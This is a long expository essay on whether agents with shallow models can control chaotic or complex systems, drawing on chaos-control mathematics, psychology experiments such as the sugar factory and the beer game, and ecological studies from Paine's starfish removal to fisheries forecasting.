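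Vonich and Hakim go further and dispute the two-week limit itself. They took GraphCast, another machine-learning model, and adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until each matched what the weather later did. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary errors in such data, yet they cut the error at ten days by 86%. In a subset of 61 forecasts with a longer adjustment period, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. No forecaster could have made these adjustments at the time, because they required data on the later weather. They were also partly specific to GraphCast. At four days they reduced its error by 62%, but that of Pangu-Weather by only 21%. The results seem to weaken the case for a two-week limit, but nobody yet has a way of forecasting past it in real time.

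### Predicting the statistics

A system can be hopeless to predict in detail and easy to predict on average. The logistic map is a one-line example:

x′ = rx(1 − x)

Here x might be this year's insect population as a share of its maximum, x′ next year's, and r the growth rate. At r = 4, errors double at each step on average, so a forecaster who knows x to one part in a billion can predict only about 30 steps ahead. Yet from almost any starting point, x spends exactly a third of its time below 0.25 in the long run.

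This fraction describes the sequence of values roughly as climate describes weather. Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days, a weather simulation does worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Many decisions require only the statistics. For example, an engineer designing a sea wall needs to know how often large storms come, not when the next one will. But Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started.

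This difference affects what an agent can achieve without a model. If the butterfly effect is real, a wave of the hand may determine which town a storm hits some weeks later. The gesture requires no knowledge and has a large effect on the town, but nobody can use it to choose the town, and it leaves the climate unchanged. To change a system's statistics, an agent has to change a parameter like r, and then it needs to know only how the averages respond.

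### Control by small corrections

A controller that can lower r from 3.9 to 2 can end the chaos without observing anything, because x then settles at 0.5 from any starting value between 0 and 1. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, asked what a controller could do if such a large change were impossible or too costly.

Their method works because chaotic motion typically contains infinitely many regular motions, all of them unstable. The system occasionally passes close to each one and then drifts away. A controller can pick one, wait for the system to come near, and keep it there with small corrections.

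On the logistic map with r = 3.9, the simplest regular motion is to stay at the point where x′ = x, which is 1 − 1/r ≈ 0.744. Near this point the slope of the map is 2 − r = −1.9, so a small deviation becomes 1.9 times as large at the next step and changes sides. Changing r by Δr moves the next value of x by x(1 − x)Δr, or about 0.19Δr. The controller chooses Δr so that the two effects cancel:

−1.9(x − 0.744) + 0.19Δr = 0, so Δr ≈ 10(x − 0.744)

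So the correction to r is about 10 times the deviation in x. The table shows what happens when x starts 0.01 above the target.

| Step | Deviation without control | Deviation with control | Correction to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0997 |
| 1 | −0.019 | −0.0009 | −0.0088 |
| 2 | 0.035 | −0.000007 | −0.00007 |
| 3 | −0.072 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.117 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
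| 5 | −0.275 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Without control, x has drifted away from the target to about 0.47 by the fifth step, whereas the controlled x is very close to the target after two steps, and by then the corrections are almost zero.

The controller uses only the position of the target and the multiplier of 10, not the equation of the map. Ott and colleagues assumed that the equations were unknown and that the controller would estimate these local numbers from a record of the system's behaviour. It looks for moments when the system nearly repeats itself, fits a straight line to what happened next, and then changes r slightly to find out how far the balance point moves. The estimates can be rough, because for small deviations any multiplier between about 4.7 and 15.2 brings x to the target, though more slowly than the best one. These numbers amount to a shallow model that covers a single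 neighbourhood and predicts one step ahead.

A method named after Pyragas needs even less. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) describes how it compares the system's present state with its state one period earlier and acts to reduce the difference. On the logistic map, a controller could change r by 4 times the latest change in x. Once x came near the balance point, it would stay there, even though the controller was never given that point's location. However, according to *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos*, the method works only over a limited range of conditions and fails when the chaos becomes strong enough.

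Ditto and colleagues were the first to use Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method in a laboratory, at the end of 1990. As Boccaletti and colleagues recount, the experiment used a thin 10 cm ribbon, fixed at its base, in an oscillating magnetic field that changed its stiffness. The ribbon swayed chaotically while an optical sensor tracked its position. Ditto's team had no equations for the ribbon, but by making small adjustments to one parameter they held it in a motion that repeated every cycle, and could switch it at will to one that repeated every two. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists similar successes with a laser, a chemical reaction and a loop of convecting fluid.

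### Speed in place of foresight

In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Heninger argued that someone who cannot predict a system cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. He also observed that professional pinball players do well by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up predictable ramps, away from the chaotic part of the board. When the essay was discussed on the forum LessWrong, several readers thought this observation refuted his conclusion, since it shows that good players don't need to predict twelve bounces. In the longest reply, one reader argued that fast control, good prediction and powerful interventions can substitute for one another.

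The readers have the stronger argument about control. A player who could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm after each bounce and nudge it could keep it among the disks indefinitely, because the uncertainty would grow to perhaps half a millimetre before the next measurement reduced it. If the player measured only once, at the start, an initial uncertainty of 0.1 mm would grow to more than a disk's radius at the fourth bounce. Heninger's game doesn't allow nudges, so his calculation gives a limit on what a player can achieve through the launch alone.

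The logistic map shows how much fast feedback matters. If each reading of x reaches the controller one step late, and the controller still corrects in proportion to the reading, the range of multipliers that work shrinks from 4.7–15.2 to between −5.2 and −4.7, about a twentieth as wide. (The sign is reversed because x moves to the other side of the fixed point at every step.) If the slope there were steeper than −2, no multiplier would work. The controller could compensate for the delay by calculating the current x from the old reading and its own last correction. But it would then have to predict two steps ahead instead of one, and every further step of delay would add another. Errors in its readings also grow by a factor of 1.9 with each step, or about 600 over ten steps. A controller that observes rarely or acts late therefore needs a more accurate model and has to predict further ahead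 with it.

### Waiting, many variables and systems that adapt

A controller limited to small corrections must wait for the system to come close to its target. If it can change r by at most 0.1, it can act only when x is within 0.01 of the target. If x were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this would happen about once in 50 steps, or once in 500 if r could change by at most 0.01. Noise can force the controller to wait again. In simulations by Ott and colleagues, random shocks occasionally knocked the system away from its target, and it then wandered chaotically until it happened to return. An agent could not rely on this method if it had a deadline or if a single excursion would be a disaster.

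The choice of targets is also limited, because small corrections can hold a system only in a motion that it already passes through. They cannot keep x at 0.5, for example, because with r near 3.9 the value after 0.5 is always about 0.975. An agent that wants any other motion needs a larger intervention.

Systems with many variables are harder to control. If five independent variables each came close enough to their targets once in 50 steps, all five would do so together only once in about 300 million steps. Real systems are often easier. According to *Improved control of delayed measured systems*, a system with only one unstable direction can be treated like a map with one variable. Where one part drives the rest, controlling that part may be enough, and *Almost Periodicity in Chaos* (2017) uses a logistic map at r = 3.9 in this way to stabilise a six-dimensional system. A controller can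 also shorten the wait, sometimes by orders of magnitude, by guiding the system towards its target, but it then generally needs a model of more than the target's surroundings. Controlling chaos that is spread out in space, as in turbulence or a fibrillating heart, was still an open question in 2000, according to Boccaletti and colleagues.

The local numbers can also go out of date. If r drifts from 3.9 to 3.7, the balance point moves from 0.744 to 0.730, and a controller that keeps its old numbers will push x out to about 0.705 whenever x comes near the old target. A controller can cope with slow drift by re-estimating the numbers. This is harder when the system adapts to the controller, because the controller's own actions then change the numbers. For example, traders change their behaviour once they notice a pattern in a central bank's interventions, and insects evolve resistance to a pesticide.

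## Experiments with people who control systems they do not understand

The controller of the logistic map needed only two numbers because it could observe and correct at every step. Psychologists have tested whether people can control systems in a similar way. They ask volunteers to run a small simulated system or improve a real device, then assess how much they know about how it works.

### The sugar factory

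Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the player decides how many workers to employ, and tries to keep the output at 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation behind the game, which the player never sees:

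Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

P is the output in thousands of tons, W is the workforce in hundreds, and both stay between 1 and 12. On two-thirds of the turns, the output also rises or falls at random by 1,000 tons.

The equation is awkward because the same workforce produces different amounts depending on the previous output. Suppose the last output was 5,000 tons and the player hires 700 workers. Leaving chance aside, the factory produces the target of 9,000 tons, since 2 × 7 − 5 = 9 with workers counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. A player who repeats what worked and hires 700 again gets 5,000. If the player hires 900 every time, starting from an output of 6,000, production alternates between 12,000 and 6,000. Someone who knew the equation would use the same units and choose a number of workers halfway between the last output and the target.

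Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Explaining the system to people improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk through their choices aloud. People who controlled the system well tended to give worse answers than those who controlled it badly. Broadbent and his colleagues came to distinguish deliberate learning, which is easy to report, from passively picking up which events go together.

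Buchner and colleagues suspected a simpler cause. There are 144 combinations of previous output and workforce, and in 30 turns a player meets only about 20 of them. A good controller keeps returning to the few combinations near the target, and so has less experience to draw on when the questions cover the whole range. In their first experiment, 38 students in Bonn played two blocks of 30 turns each. In the second block, students who had met more combinations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between hits and correct answers was only −0.10, which was not statistically significant. Berry and Broadbent had earlier reported ten such correlations, of which nine were negative but only one was significant by itself.

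A second experiment, with 81 students, fitted the explanation less well. Half of the students had to aim at a new target in every block, so they met more combinations than those with a single target, about 40 compared with 31. They answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 compared with 9.7, although according to the explanation they should have answered more.

Researchers disagree about what the players had learned. They may have memorised instances ("from 5,000 tons, 700 workers gave 9,000") or worked out a rule. In the first experiment, the students correctly answered 56% of the questions about combinations they had met, which suggests memory. But they also correctly answered 39% of the questions about combinations they had not met, and guessing would have given at most 25%. In the second experiment, the students with changing targets did relatively well on questions that a very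 simple rule could answer, namely that the smallest possible workforce always gives the smallest output and the largest gives the largest. Most players probably did some of each. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) adds that it is hard to establish whether such knowledge is explicit at all.

Remembered instances amount to a shallow model, and the control that came with them was also modest. An output within 1,000 tons of the target counted as a hit, and the Bonn students averaged about 8 hits in the first block and 9 in the second. Picking workforces at random would give 3 or 4, and a player who knew the equation could expect about 25. Berry and Broadbent's volunteers did somewhat better, but the sugar factory results still seem closer to partial control with partial understanding than to mastery without understanding.

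### Dörner's simulated towns

Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist, gave people much larger systems to control. His Berlin lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (Dörner, 1983) described Lohhausen, a simulated small town in central Europe that each volunteer governed for 120 simulated months. The volunteers heard about many problems, from youth unemployment to the tiles in the swimming pool. They could ask any question and take any measure, and a computer calculated the effects on the town's capital, production, unemployment, housing and general contentment. According to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a summary of his work, 48 people served as mayor and many ruined the town.

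Dörner compared the most successful mayors with the least successful. The bad mayors often attended to whatever was most obviously wrong, then dropped it as soon as something else looked worse. A mayor who works this way neglects slow trends until they become crises. The good mayors decided what they wanted, kept to much the same policy areas from one session to the next, and supported each main measure with smaller ones. The bad mayors made isolated decisions, so they had nothing in place to deal with side effects. The two groups asked similar questions at first, but later the good mayors asked fewer and more detailed ones. The good mayors also stopped more often to consider whether their approach was working.

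In Tanaland, a simulated region of Africa with farmers and herders, players who set out to improve people's lives often ended with a famine. Their early success usually caused it, because better food and medical care raised the population until it outgrew the food supply. When things went badly in these simulations, some players turned vicious. Dörner describes people who responded to a fall in factory output by threatening to execute workers for sabotage, and one who responded to a famine by saying that the inhabitants would have to tighten their belts for their grandchildren's sake.

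Dörner says that neither intelligence nor education explained who did well, and that scientists did no better than people from the humanities. But with only 48 mayors, any correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from intelligence.

The failed mayors had very large effects on Lohhausen, and in that sense these experiments support the view that disturbing a system takes little understanding of it. But the mayors could not steer the town. They also had a dictator's powers, which made it easier to do damage without knowing how the town worked.

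### The beer game

So many things happen at once in Lohhausen that it is hard to tell which misunderstanding did the harm. The beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management, isolates the misjudging of delays. Sterman (1987) used the game in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* to measure the cost of this mistake, and published the results in a journal in 1989.

Four players form a chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player ships beer to the customer below and orders more beer from the supplier above, which takes three weeks or more to arrive. Each player pays 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar for each case owed to a customer. The public buys four cases a week until week 5, and eight a week from then on. Only the retailer sees these purchases, and the players may not confer.

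This single step in demand caused large swings in the chain. Stocks ran out, orders shot up, and then far too much beer arrived. The factory player's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what the public was buying. The average team ran up costs of $2,028, against $204 for a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had. Sterman took these figures from the 11 teams (44 people), out of 48, whose written records were accurate enough to analyse. The teams he left out tended to do slightly worse, so the average cost across all 48 was probably higher.

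He then fitted a rule to each player's orders. Under this rule, a player orders what customers are expected to take, plus some fraction of the gap between the desired and actual stock, after subtracting beer already on order. The rule accounted for about 71% of the variation in orders. On average, players subtracted only about a third of the beer already on order (a weight of 0.34, where 1 would mean subtracting all of it), so they kept ordering to cover a shortage they had already dealt with.

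A small example shows how much damage a manager can do by ignoring beer already on order. Suppose a warehouse is 9 cases short, deliveries take three weeks, and demand is steady. Each week the manager orders two-thirds of the shortage on top of normal orders. One version of the manager ignores the extra beer already on order, and the other subtracts it from the shortage first.

| Week | Shortage if the manager ignores beer on order | Shortage if the manager subtracts it |
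|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | −3 | 1 |
| 7 | −11 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | almost 0 |
| 12 | 12.3 | almost 0 |

By the time the first extra delivery arrives, the manager who forgets past orders has ordered 18 extra cases to replace 9, and the swings between shortage and surplus then grow. The other manager can avoid this without a theory of the supply chain by keeping a record of past orders.

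The same is true of the $204 rule. A player could follow it without knowing that the chain amplifies orders, or even that the other players exist. But Sterman found the best settings for the rule by simulating the whole game many times, which required a fairly deep model. An agent without such a model might reach similar settings by playing repeatedly, if it drew the right lesson from each game.

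Most players misjudged what had caused the swings in orders. Asked afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a large wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. They blamed customers for swings that their own teams had produced, and many thought that better forecasts would have helped. Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast would not save a manager who forgets the beer already on order. The mistake was understandable, since most players could not see what customers were ordering, but it would have led them to work on the wrong problem in the next game. Professional experience does not seem to help. Managers of farms and natural resources who played the game on training courses did at least as badly as typical players.

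### The wheel

Maxime Derex and colleagues gave people a much easier task in 2019. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a track one metre long. Participants could set the weight on each spoke to any of 12 positions, and they tried to make the wheel descend as fast as possible. Only two things affect the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, and an off-centre balance can give it a better start.

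The volunteers were French university students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and passed the last two designs, with their results, to the next student. Students were paid partly according to how well the next student did. After the fifth attempt, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The average final speed rose from 124 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 146 for the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to about 25. The maximum possible speed was about 154 metres an hour, so the chains achieved about 70% of the possible improvement. The average score on the test of understanding went from 4.6 to 4.5 out of 10.

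In another 14 chains, students could also write a theory for their successor, which made no clear difference to the speed of the wheels. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors, 32 received one about a single factor, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about a single factor explored less. Those who had read about weights near the axle built compact, balanced wheels, and they understood that factor better than students with no theory but the other factor worse. A partial model can therefore keep an agent from learning some of what it would otherwise have learned by trying things.

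The result fits what anthropologists call the cultural niche hypothesis, the idea that people keep small improvements over generations without needing to understand them. The rival cognitive niche hypothesis attributes technology to causal reasoning. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher at a Max Planck institute, praised the experiment but said it did not refute the cognitive niche hypothesis. He argued that imperfect understanding still counts as understanding and that the students had not tinkered at random.

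He seems to be right about this. The four weights allow 20,736 arrangements and a chain had 25 attempts, so blind search would have had little chance of getting close to the best design. But the students mostly kept the centre of mass near the axle or in the quarter of the wheel where it helps, and they scored above chance on the test from the first generation on. The experiment shows that performance can improve a great deal while understanding stays the same, but not that understanding is unnecessary.

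*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that people can copy a technique successfully without knowing why it works, as long as the situation stays the same. But it argues that they need to know the reason to adapt the technique when the old materials run out or the environment changes. The wheel experiment did not test this, because the track, wheel and goal were the same for everyone.

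### What bowmakers know

Results from students using an unfamiliar toy may also not apply to people whose living depends on a technology. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood therefore studied the Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania who hunt with bows they make themselves. Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bowmakers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw, or if the string sat further from the wood. They then compared the answers with engineering research.

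The bowmakers understood only some of the trade-offs, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Boys start making bows as early as age three, yet older men knew no more about the mechanics than younger ones, so decades of practice had apparently not deepened their models. This resembles the sugar factory result, but the bowmakers were experts, and their bows provide most of their families' meat. Harris said that a complete causal understanding is not necessary, but that some features of the bows and arrows were more likely to go with causal knowledge. He did not interpret the results as favouring either hypothesis.

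Other researchers still think that such tools require considerable reasoning. Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018), in *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, distinguish seven grades of causal thinking and ask which of them people need for spears, bows and poisoned arrows. The Past's *Technological evolution* quotes the archaeologist Anders Högberg, who regards prehistoric arrow poison as a clear sign that its makers understood cause and effect. These arguments infer understanding from the tool, and the wheel experiment casts doubt on that inference. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which people made baskets, some without seeing anyone else do it. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* attributes their success to reasoning about what would hold the basket together and what it was for, but acknowledges that working out how a finished object was made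 gets harder as its construction becomes more obscure.

The disagreement may come partly from treating refinement and invention as the same thing. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* explains that a bow stores energy in bent wood, whereas a spear-thrower only lengthens the arm. No series of small improvements to a spear-thrower obviously leads to a bow. The students in the wheel experiment were given the design and only had to adjust it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people invent a wheel.

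### When trial and error is enough

Side by side, the four tasks suggest what a person with a shallow model needs from a system.

| Task | When results appear | Opportunities to learn | Cost of a mistake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | In about half a minute | 25 attempts per chain | One attempt | About 70% of the possible improvement |
| Sugar factory | On the next turn | 60 turns | Usually a turn or two | About twice as many hits as chance |
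| Beer game | Three weeks later or more | One game of about 36 weeks | Weeks of surplus or unfilled orders | Ten times the benchmark cost |
| Lohhausen | Often months or years later | One town for ten years | Can last for the rest of the game | Many ruined towns |

Fast feedback makes it easier to tell which action had which result. In the beer game, a player places several more orders before the first one arrives, which makes it hard to connect an order with its effect. Repetition lets people discard what failed, provided the failures are reversible. When a student's wheel never rolled down, the chain lost only one attempt. The system also has to stay the same, because otherwise what people remember about what worked goes out of date.

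The sugar factory suggests another condition, that the system starts from the same state on every attempt. The wheel meets this condition because it always starts from the top of the track. People found the factory difficult, even though it is fast, stable and forgiving, because each turn begins where the last one ended and the same action therefore gives different results. When earlier actions affect a system's current state, the agent must remember the circumstances in which an action worked as well as the action itself.

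These comparisons cannot show how much each condition contributes, because the four tasks differ in all of the conditions at once, as well as in their subjects and measures of success. They do suggest that some real systems are poorly suited to this kind of learning. If a lake takes ten years to respond to a cut in phosphorus, the 25 attempts that a chain of students made in one experiment would take 250 years. Real campaigns have sometimes avoided this problem by trying a method in one district before moving on to the next, but nobody can do that when only one such system exists.

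### From the laboratory to real societies

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to governments and economies, and for Dörner's towns the simulation itself is a source of doubt. *notes on the logic of failure* (2016) objects that it is unclear how the simulation decided the results of players' actions, which left the experimenters much room to influence which behaviour succeeded. If the programmers believed that a town rewards coordinated policies, coordinated mayors would do well in it, whether or not real towns work that way. Dörner also picked out the habits of good and bad mayors after seeing who had done well. The findings are best read as hypotheses about how people fail. The sugar factory and the wheel do not have the problem of unclear rules, since one has a published equation and the other obeys the laws of physics.

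The players were also mostly beginners who worked alone and against the clock. A real mayor has advisers, statistics, predecessors and years to learn, but also opponents who may stop a foolish plan or wreck a good one. Nobody in Lohhausen could vote a mayor out or refuse to carry out an order. Sterman notes that managers in real firms have more time and information than players of the beer game, but that the information is often late and contradictory, and the managers have many other decisions to make.

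Sterman also looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. In American industrial data from 1947 to 1987, the output of consumer goods typically varied by about 6% around its trend, while the output of raw and processed materials, which are further from the customer, varied by 10%. Materials production also lagged behind consumer goods production. These findings match the results of the beer game, although other causes of business cycles could produce them too. Sterman does not believe that real managers forget what they have ordered, but he suspects that each firm knows only its own plans for new capacity and not the industry's total. If so, a firm with perfect records and an excellent model of its own business could still help to cause a glut.

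## Experiments and simulations in ecology

Programmers invented the rules of Dörner's simulated towns, so it is unclear how much his volunteers' failures reveal about real towns. Ecologists can experiment on real systems, at least small ones, by removing a species and recording what happens to the others. Such experiments test whether anyone can predict the effects of a sustained change. Researchers can use simulated fisheries, whose rules they know, to test whether better predictions lead to better management.

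### Removing a starfish

Paine (1966), in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, described an experiment at Mukkaw Bay in Washington State. From June 1963 he kept a piece of rocky shore, about eight metres long and two metres from top to bottom, free of the starfish *Pisaster ochraceus*. He left the adjacent shore undisturbed for comparison. Animals and algae there compete mainly for space on the rock, and the starfish opens up space by eating mussels and barnacles.

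Barnacles benefited first, covering 60 to 80% of the available space by September, but by the following June mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding them out. Most of the algae were disappearing, and grazing animals had left for lack of room and food. The number of species fell from 15 to 8, while the comparison area looked the same as before. Some of the species that declined, including a sponge and the sea slug that feeds on it, were ones the starfish does not eat.

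Causing these changes took almost no knowledge, since anyone can pull starfish off a rock. Hunters have likewise driven species extinct without knowing what else would change. But Paine also explained the changes, proposing that predators keep a shore diverse when they stop one species from taking all the space. This model is fairly shallow, with one scarce resource and one dominant competitor, and it accounts for the main result because competition for space on that shore is so strong. It also explains why predatory snails did not save the other species, although they became 10 to 20 times as dense after the starfish had gone. Snails open one barnacle at a time, while a starfish removes 20 to 60 at once and leaves bare rock.

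Paine's experiment had only one cleared area, and the community was still changing when he published. He acknowledged that he had no data on the tiny animals living among the algae and mussels. The US Geological Survey's summary *Revisiting Paine's 1966 sea star removal experiment* (2016) reports that the mussels crowded out seven species that live directly on the rock, but that mussel beds house more than 300 others. When those species are counted, removing the starfish increased diversity. A model that could predict which species would hold the rock was wrong about the diversity of the community as a whole.

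### Why even the direction is hard to predict

Ecologists call a sustained change of this kind a press perturbation. In a pulse perturbation, they make a single change and watch the system recover. Ives, Carpenter and Dennis (1999) explain in *Community Interaction Webs and Zooplankton Responses to Planktivory Manipulations* that a species' response combines the direct effect of a perturbation with indirect effects that pass through other species. If the direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions, the result depends on their relative strength.

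A simple model with starfish, mussels and barnacles shows the problem. Let M and B be the amounts of mussels and barnacles, and S the number of starfish, which the experimenter controls:

dM/dt = M(1 − M − cB − mS)

dB/dt = B(1 − B − cM − bS)

Here c is the strength of competition for space, and m and b measure how heavily the starfish prey on mussels and barnacles. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the long-run amount of barnacles, provided that both species survive:

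B = (1 − c − (b − cm)S) / (1 − c²)

Removing starfish affects barnacles directly, because fewer of them get eaten (b), and indirectly, because they have more mussels to compete with (cm). In the long run, the barnacles gain if b is greater than cm and lose if b is smaller. The table uses c = 0.5, m = 0.4 and S = 1, so the two effects balance at b = 0.2.

| Predation on barnacles, b | Barnacles with starfish | Barnacles long after removal | Change |
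|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.67 | −17% |
| 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.67 | −9% |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.67 | +11% |
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.67 | +25% |

An ecologist who knew only that b was between 0.1 and 0.3 could not predict whether barnacles would increase or decrease. Watching for a few months would not show which, because barnacles in this model always increase at first. The direct effect is immediate, and the mussels take time to grow. The barnacles at Mukkaw Bay also spread before they declined.

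The ecologist Peter Yodzis found in 1988 that the long-run results of a press perturbation to a whole community are highly indeterminate, even if ecologists know the strength of each direct interaction to within an order of magnitude. They often cannot tell whether a species will increase or decrease, or which interactions will have the largest effects. Yodzis warned that short-term observations, for example after someone adds a toxin to an ecosystem, are a poor guide to the long-term impact.

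The three-species model illustrates how that much uncertainty affects predictions. Suppose the best estimates make the direct effect three times as large as the indirect one, but b, c and m could each lie anywhere in a tenfold range centred on its estimate. If the possible values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the predicted direction is wrong about 18% of the time. Real food webs have many more indirect paths than the single one in this model.

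Novak and colleagues (2011) studied the effect of network size using real and simulated networks. They found that even with only about 25 interactions between pairs of species, ecologists would need very accurate estimates of the interactions' strengths to make useful predictions. Poor estimates were still better on average than knowing only the sign of each interaction. A diagram of who eats whom contains even less information, and Berlow and colleagues (2004) note a long-standing view among ecologists that it reveals little about how a community will respond to a perturbation.

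Interaction strengths can also differ between places, so barnacles might increase in one plot and decrease in the next. An experimenter who looked only at the average across plots could conclude that starfish have little effect. Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, therefore recommend working out which values an interaction strength could take and how likely each one is.

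These results suggest that an ecosystem is hard to steer with a fixed plan. Disturbing one is much easier, since an effect can be very large even when its direction is unknown. The results don't settle whether a manager could steer without knowing the interaction strengths, by forecasting from past data or by correcting course along the way.

### Forecasting without equations

Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, asked whether an ecologist who knows the correct equations for a population can forecast it better than one who has only past data. They simulated populations with noisy, often chaotic dynamics and fitted the correct equations to the simulated data with standard statistical techniques. They compared the resulting forecasts with those from several methods that used no equations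 for the population, including state-space reconstruction, which finds past times when the recent sequence of values resembled the present one and uses what happened next as the forecast.

State-space reconstruction gave the best short-term forecasts, even though it used data on only one variable. Forecasts from the correct equations were poor because fitting often produced parameter values far from the true ones.

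Hartig and Dormann blamed the fitting procedure in their reply, *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?* (2013). They used the logistic map from the section on chaos, with r = 3.7, and 50 observations with measurement errors of roughly 20%. In a chaotic system, even a simulation with exactly the right r soon bears no relation to the data. Its typical error is then √2 (about 1.4) times the standard deviation of the population, while a flat line at the average has an error of only one standard deviation. The procedure therefore favours values of r that are too low, at which the population is stable, and treats the real fluctuations as measurement error.

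Hartig and Dormann cut the record into ten pieces of five observations, too short for the simulations to drift far, and fitted each piece separately. Their estimates of r were almost unbiased. The resulting short-term forecasts were nearly as good as those from the true parameters, and better than the published results of the model-free methods. However, they tested only the simplest of the four population models in the original study, and did not run the model-free methods themselves. Further simulations in the same exchange again favoured state-space reconstruction, so the dispute had no clear winner. It did show that an ecologist can know the correct causal structure and still forecast poorly because the parameter values are wrong.

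In *Equation-free mechanistic ecosystem forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling*, Ye, Beamish and colleagues (2015) tested methods of this kind on a real population, the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in Canada. According to Quanta Magazine (2015), they made no assumptions about salmon biology and found that sea surface temperature helps to predict salmon numbers, although the two have no simple correlation. For one important part of the 2014 run, they forecast 4.5 to 9.1 million fish, while the official forecast was 6.9 to 20 million. The Fish Site, a news outlet for fish farmers, reported that about 8.8 million returned. The new forecast's range was much narrower, but both ranges contained the actual number, and a single year's result is weak evidence.

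Broader comparisons have produced less dramatic results. Ovando, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Improving forecasts of sockeye salmon (Oncorhynchus nerka) with parametric and nonparametric models*, tested both kinds of model on past salmon runs in Bristol Bay, Alaska, and found that individual models could cut the error by about 15% on average against a benchmark. In epidemiology, *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* compared 14 models on simulated outbreaks and found that each was the most accurate on some occasions and the least accurate on others.

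"Model-free" here means that the method has no equations for how the population works. A record of the past plus a rule for matching it to the present is still a shallow model, and it is little help to a manager considering something nobody has tried. Hartig and Dormann give this limitation as a reason to keep models of the underlying process, which may carry over better to new situations.

### Accurate forecasts and bad harvests

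A manager needs good decisions more than good forecasts, and can have one without the other. Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, simulated an ecosystem in which striped bass and cormorants feed on three competing species of herring. The manager wanted to conserve the cormorants while catching both bass and herring. The manager could count only the bass and cormorants, and had to choose fixed levels of fishing for bass and herring at the start.

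Boettiger gave the manager two simplified models that treated the herring as a single species. Only model A included the fact that bass eat herring. Its forecasts for bass and cormorants were accurate, while model B's were too high for bass and too low for cormorants. Yet model A's best plan achieved only 38% of the attainable benefit, whereas model B's achieved almost all of it. Under model A's plan the populations declined steadily, as forecast, so a manager would have seen no reason to doubt the model.

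A single fish stock makes this easier to see. Suppose a stock of size x grows each year by rx(1 − x/K), where K is the size at which it stops growing. Growth is fastest at x = K/2, whatever r is. If a manager values present and future catches equally, the best policy is to let the stock reach K/2 and then catch only the excess, a rule known as constant escapement.

Let K be 100,000 tons and r be 0.5, and suppose the manager wrongly believes that r = 1. At 50,000 tons the manager expects the stock to grow by 25,000 tons a year, but it grows by only 12,500. The policy is still optimal, because the manager leaves 50,000 tons in the sea and catches the rest. Under another common rule, constant mortality, the manager catches the same fraction of the stock every year. The best fraction is r/2, so this manager would take 50% instead of 25%. The stock can never grow by as much as 50% in a year, so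 under this rule the same mistake would shrink it towards zero.

Boettiger set up a similar choice between two growth curves. The first was far from the true curve but peaked at almost the same stock size. The second followed the true curve closely but peaked at a smaller size, so a manager who used it overfished. He then let a manager learn from experience, starting with 99% confidence in the first curve. After one update the manager was almost certain of the second, because its forecasts were much better. The manager would have done better to ignore the data and use the first curve throughout. Relative to that, Boettiger puts the value of the information at −58%, or −32% with 42 candidate curves instead of two.

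More data of the same sort would not help, because by overfishing, the manager keeps the stock in the range where the second curve forecasts well and never sees how much a larger stock would produce. Cutting the catch as an experiment would expose the error, although Boettiger cautions that experimenting is not always a good idea. Feedback control is limited here because the manager can compare the catch only with the forecast, not with the best catch possible, whereas the pinball player could see how far the ball was from where it should be.

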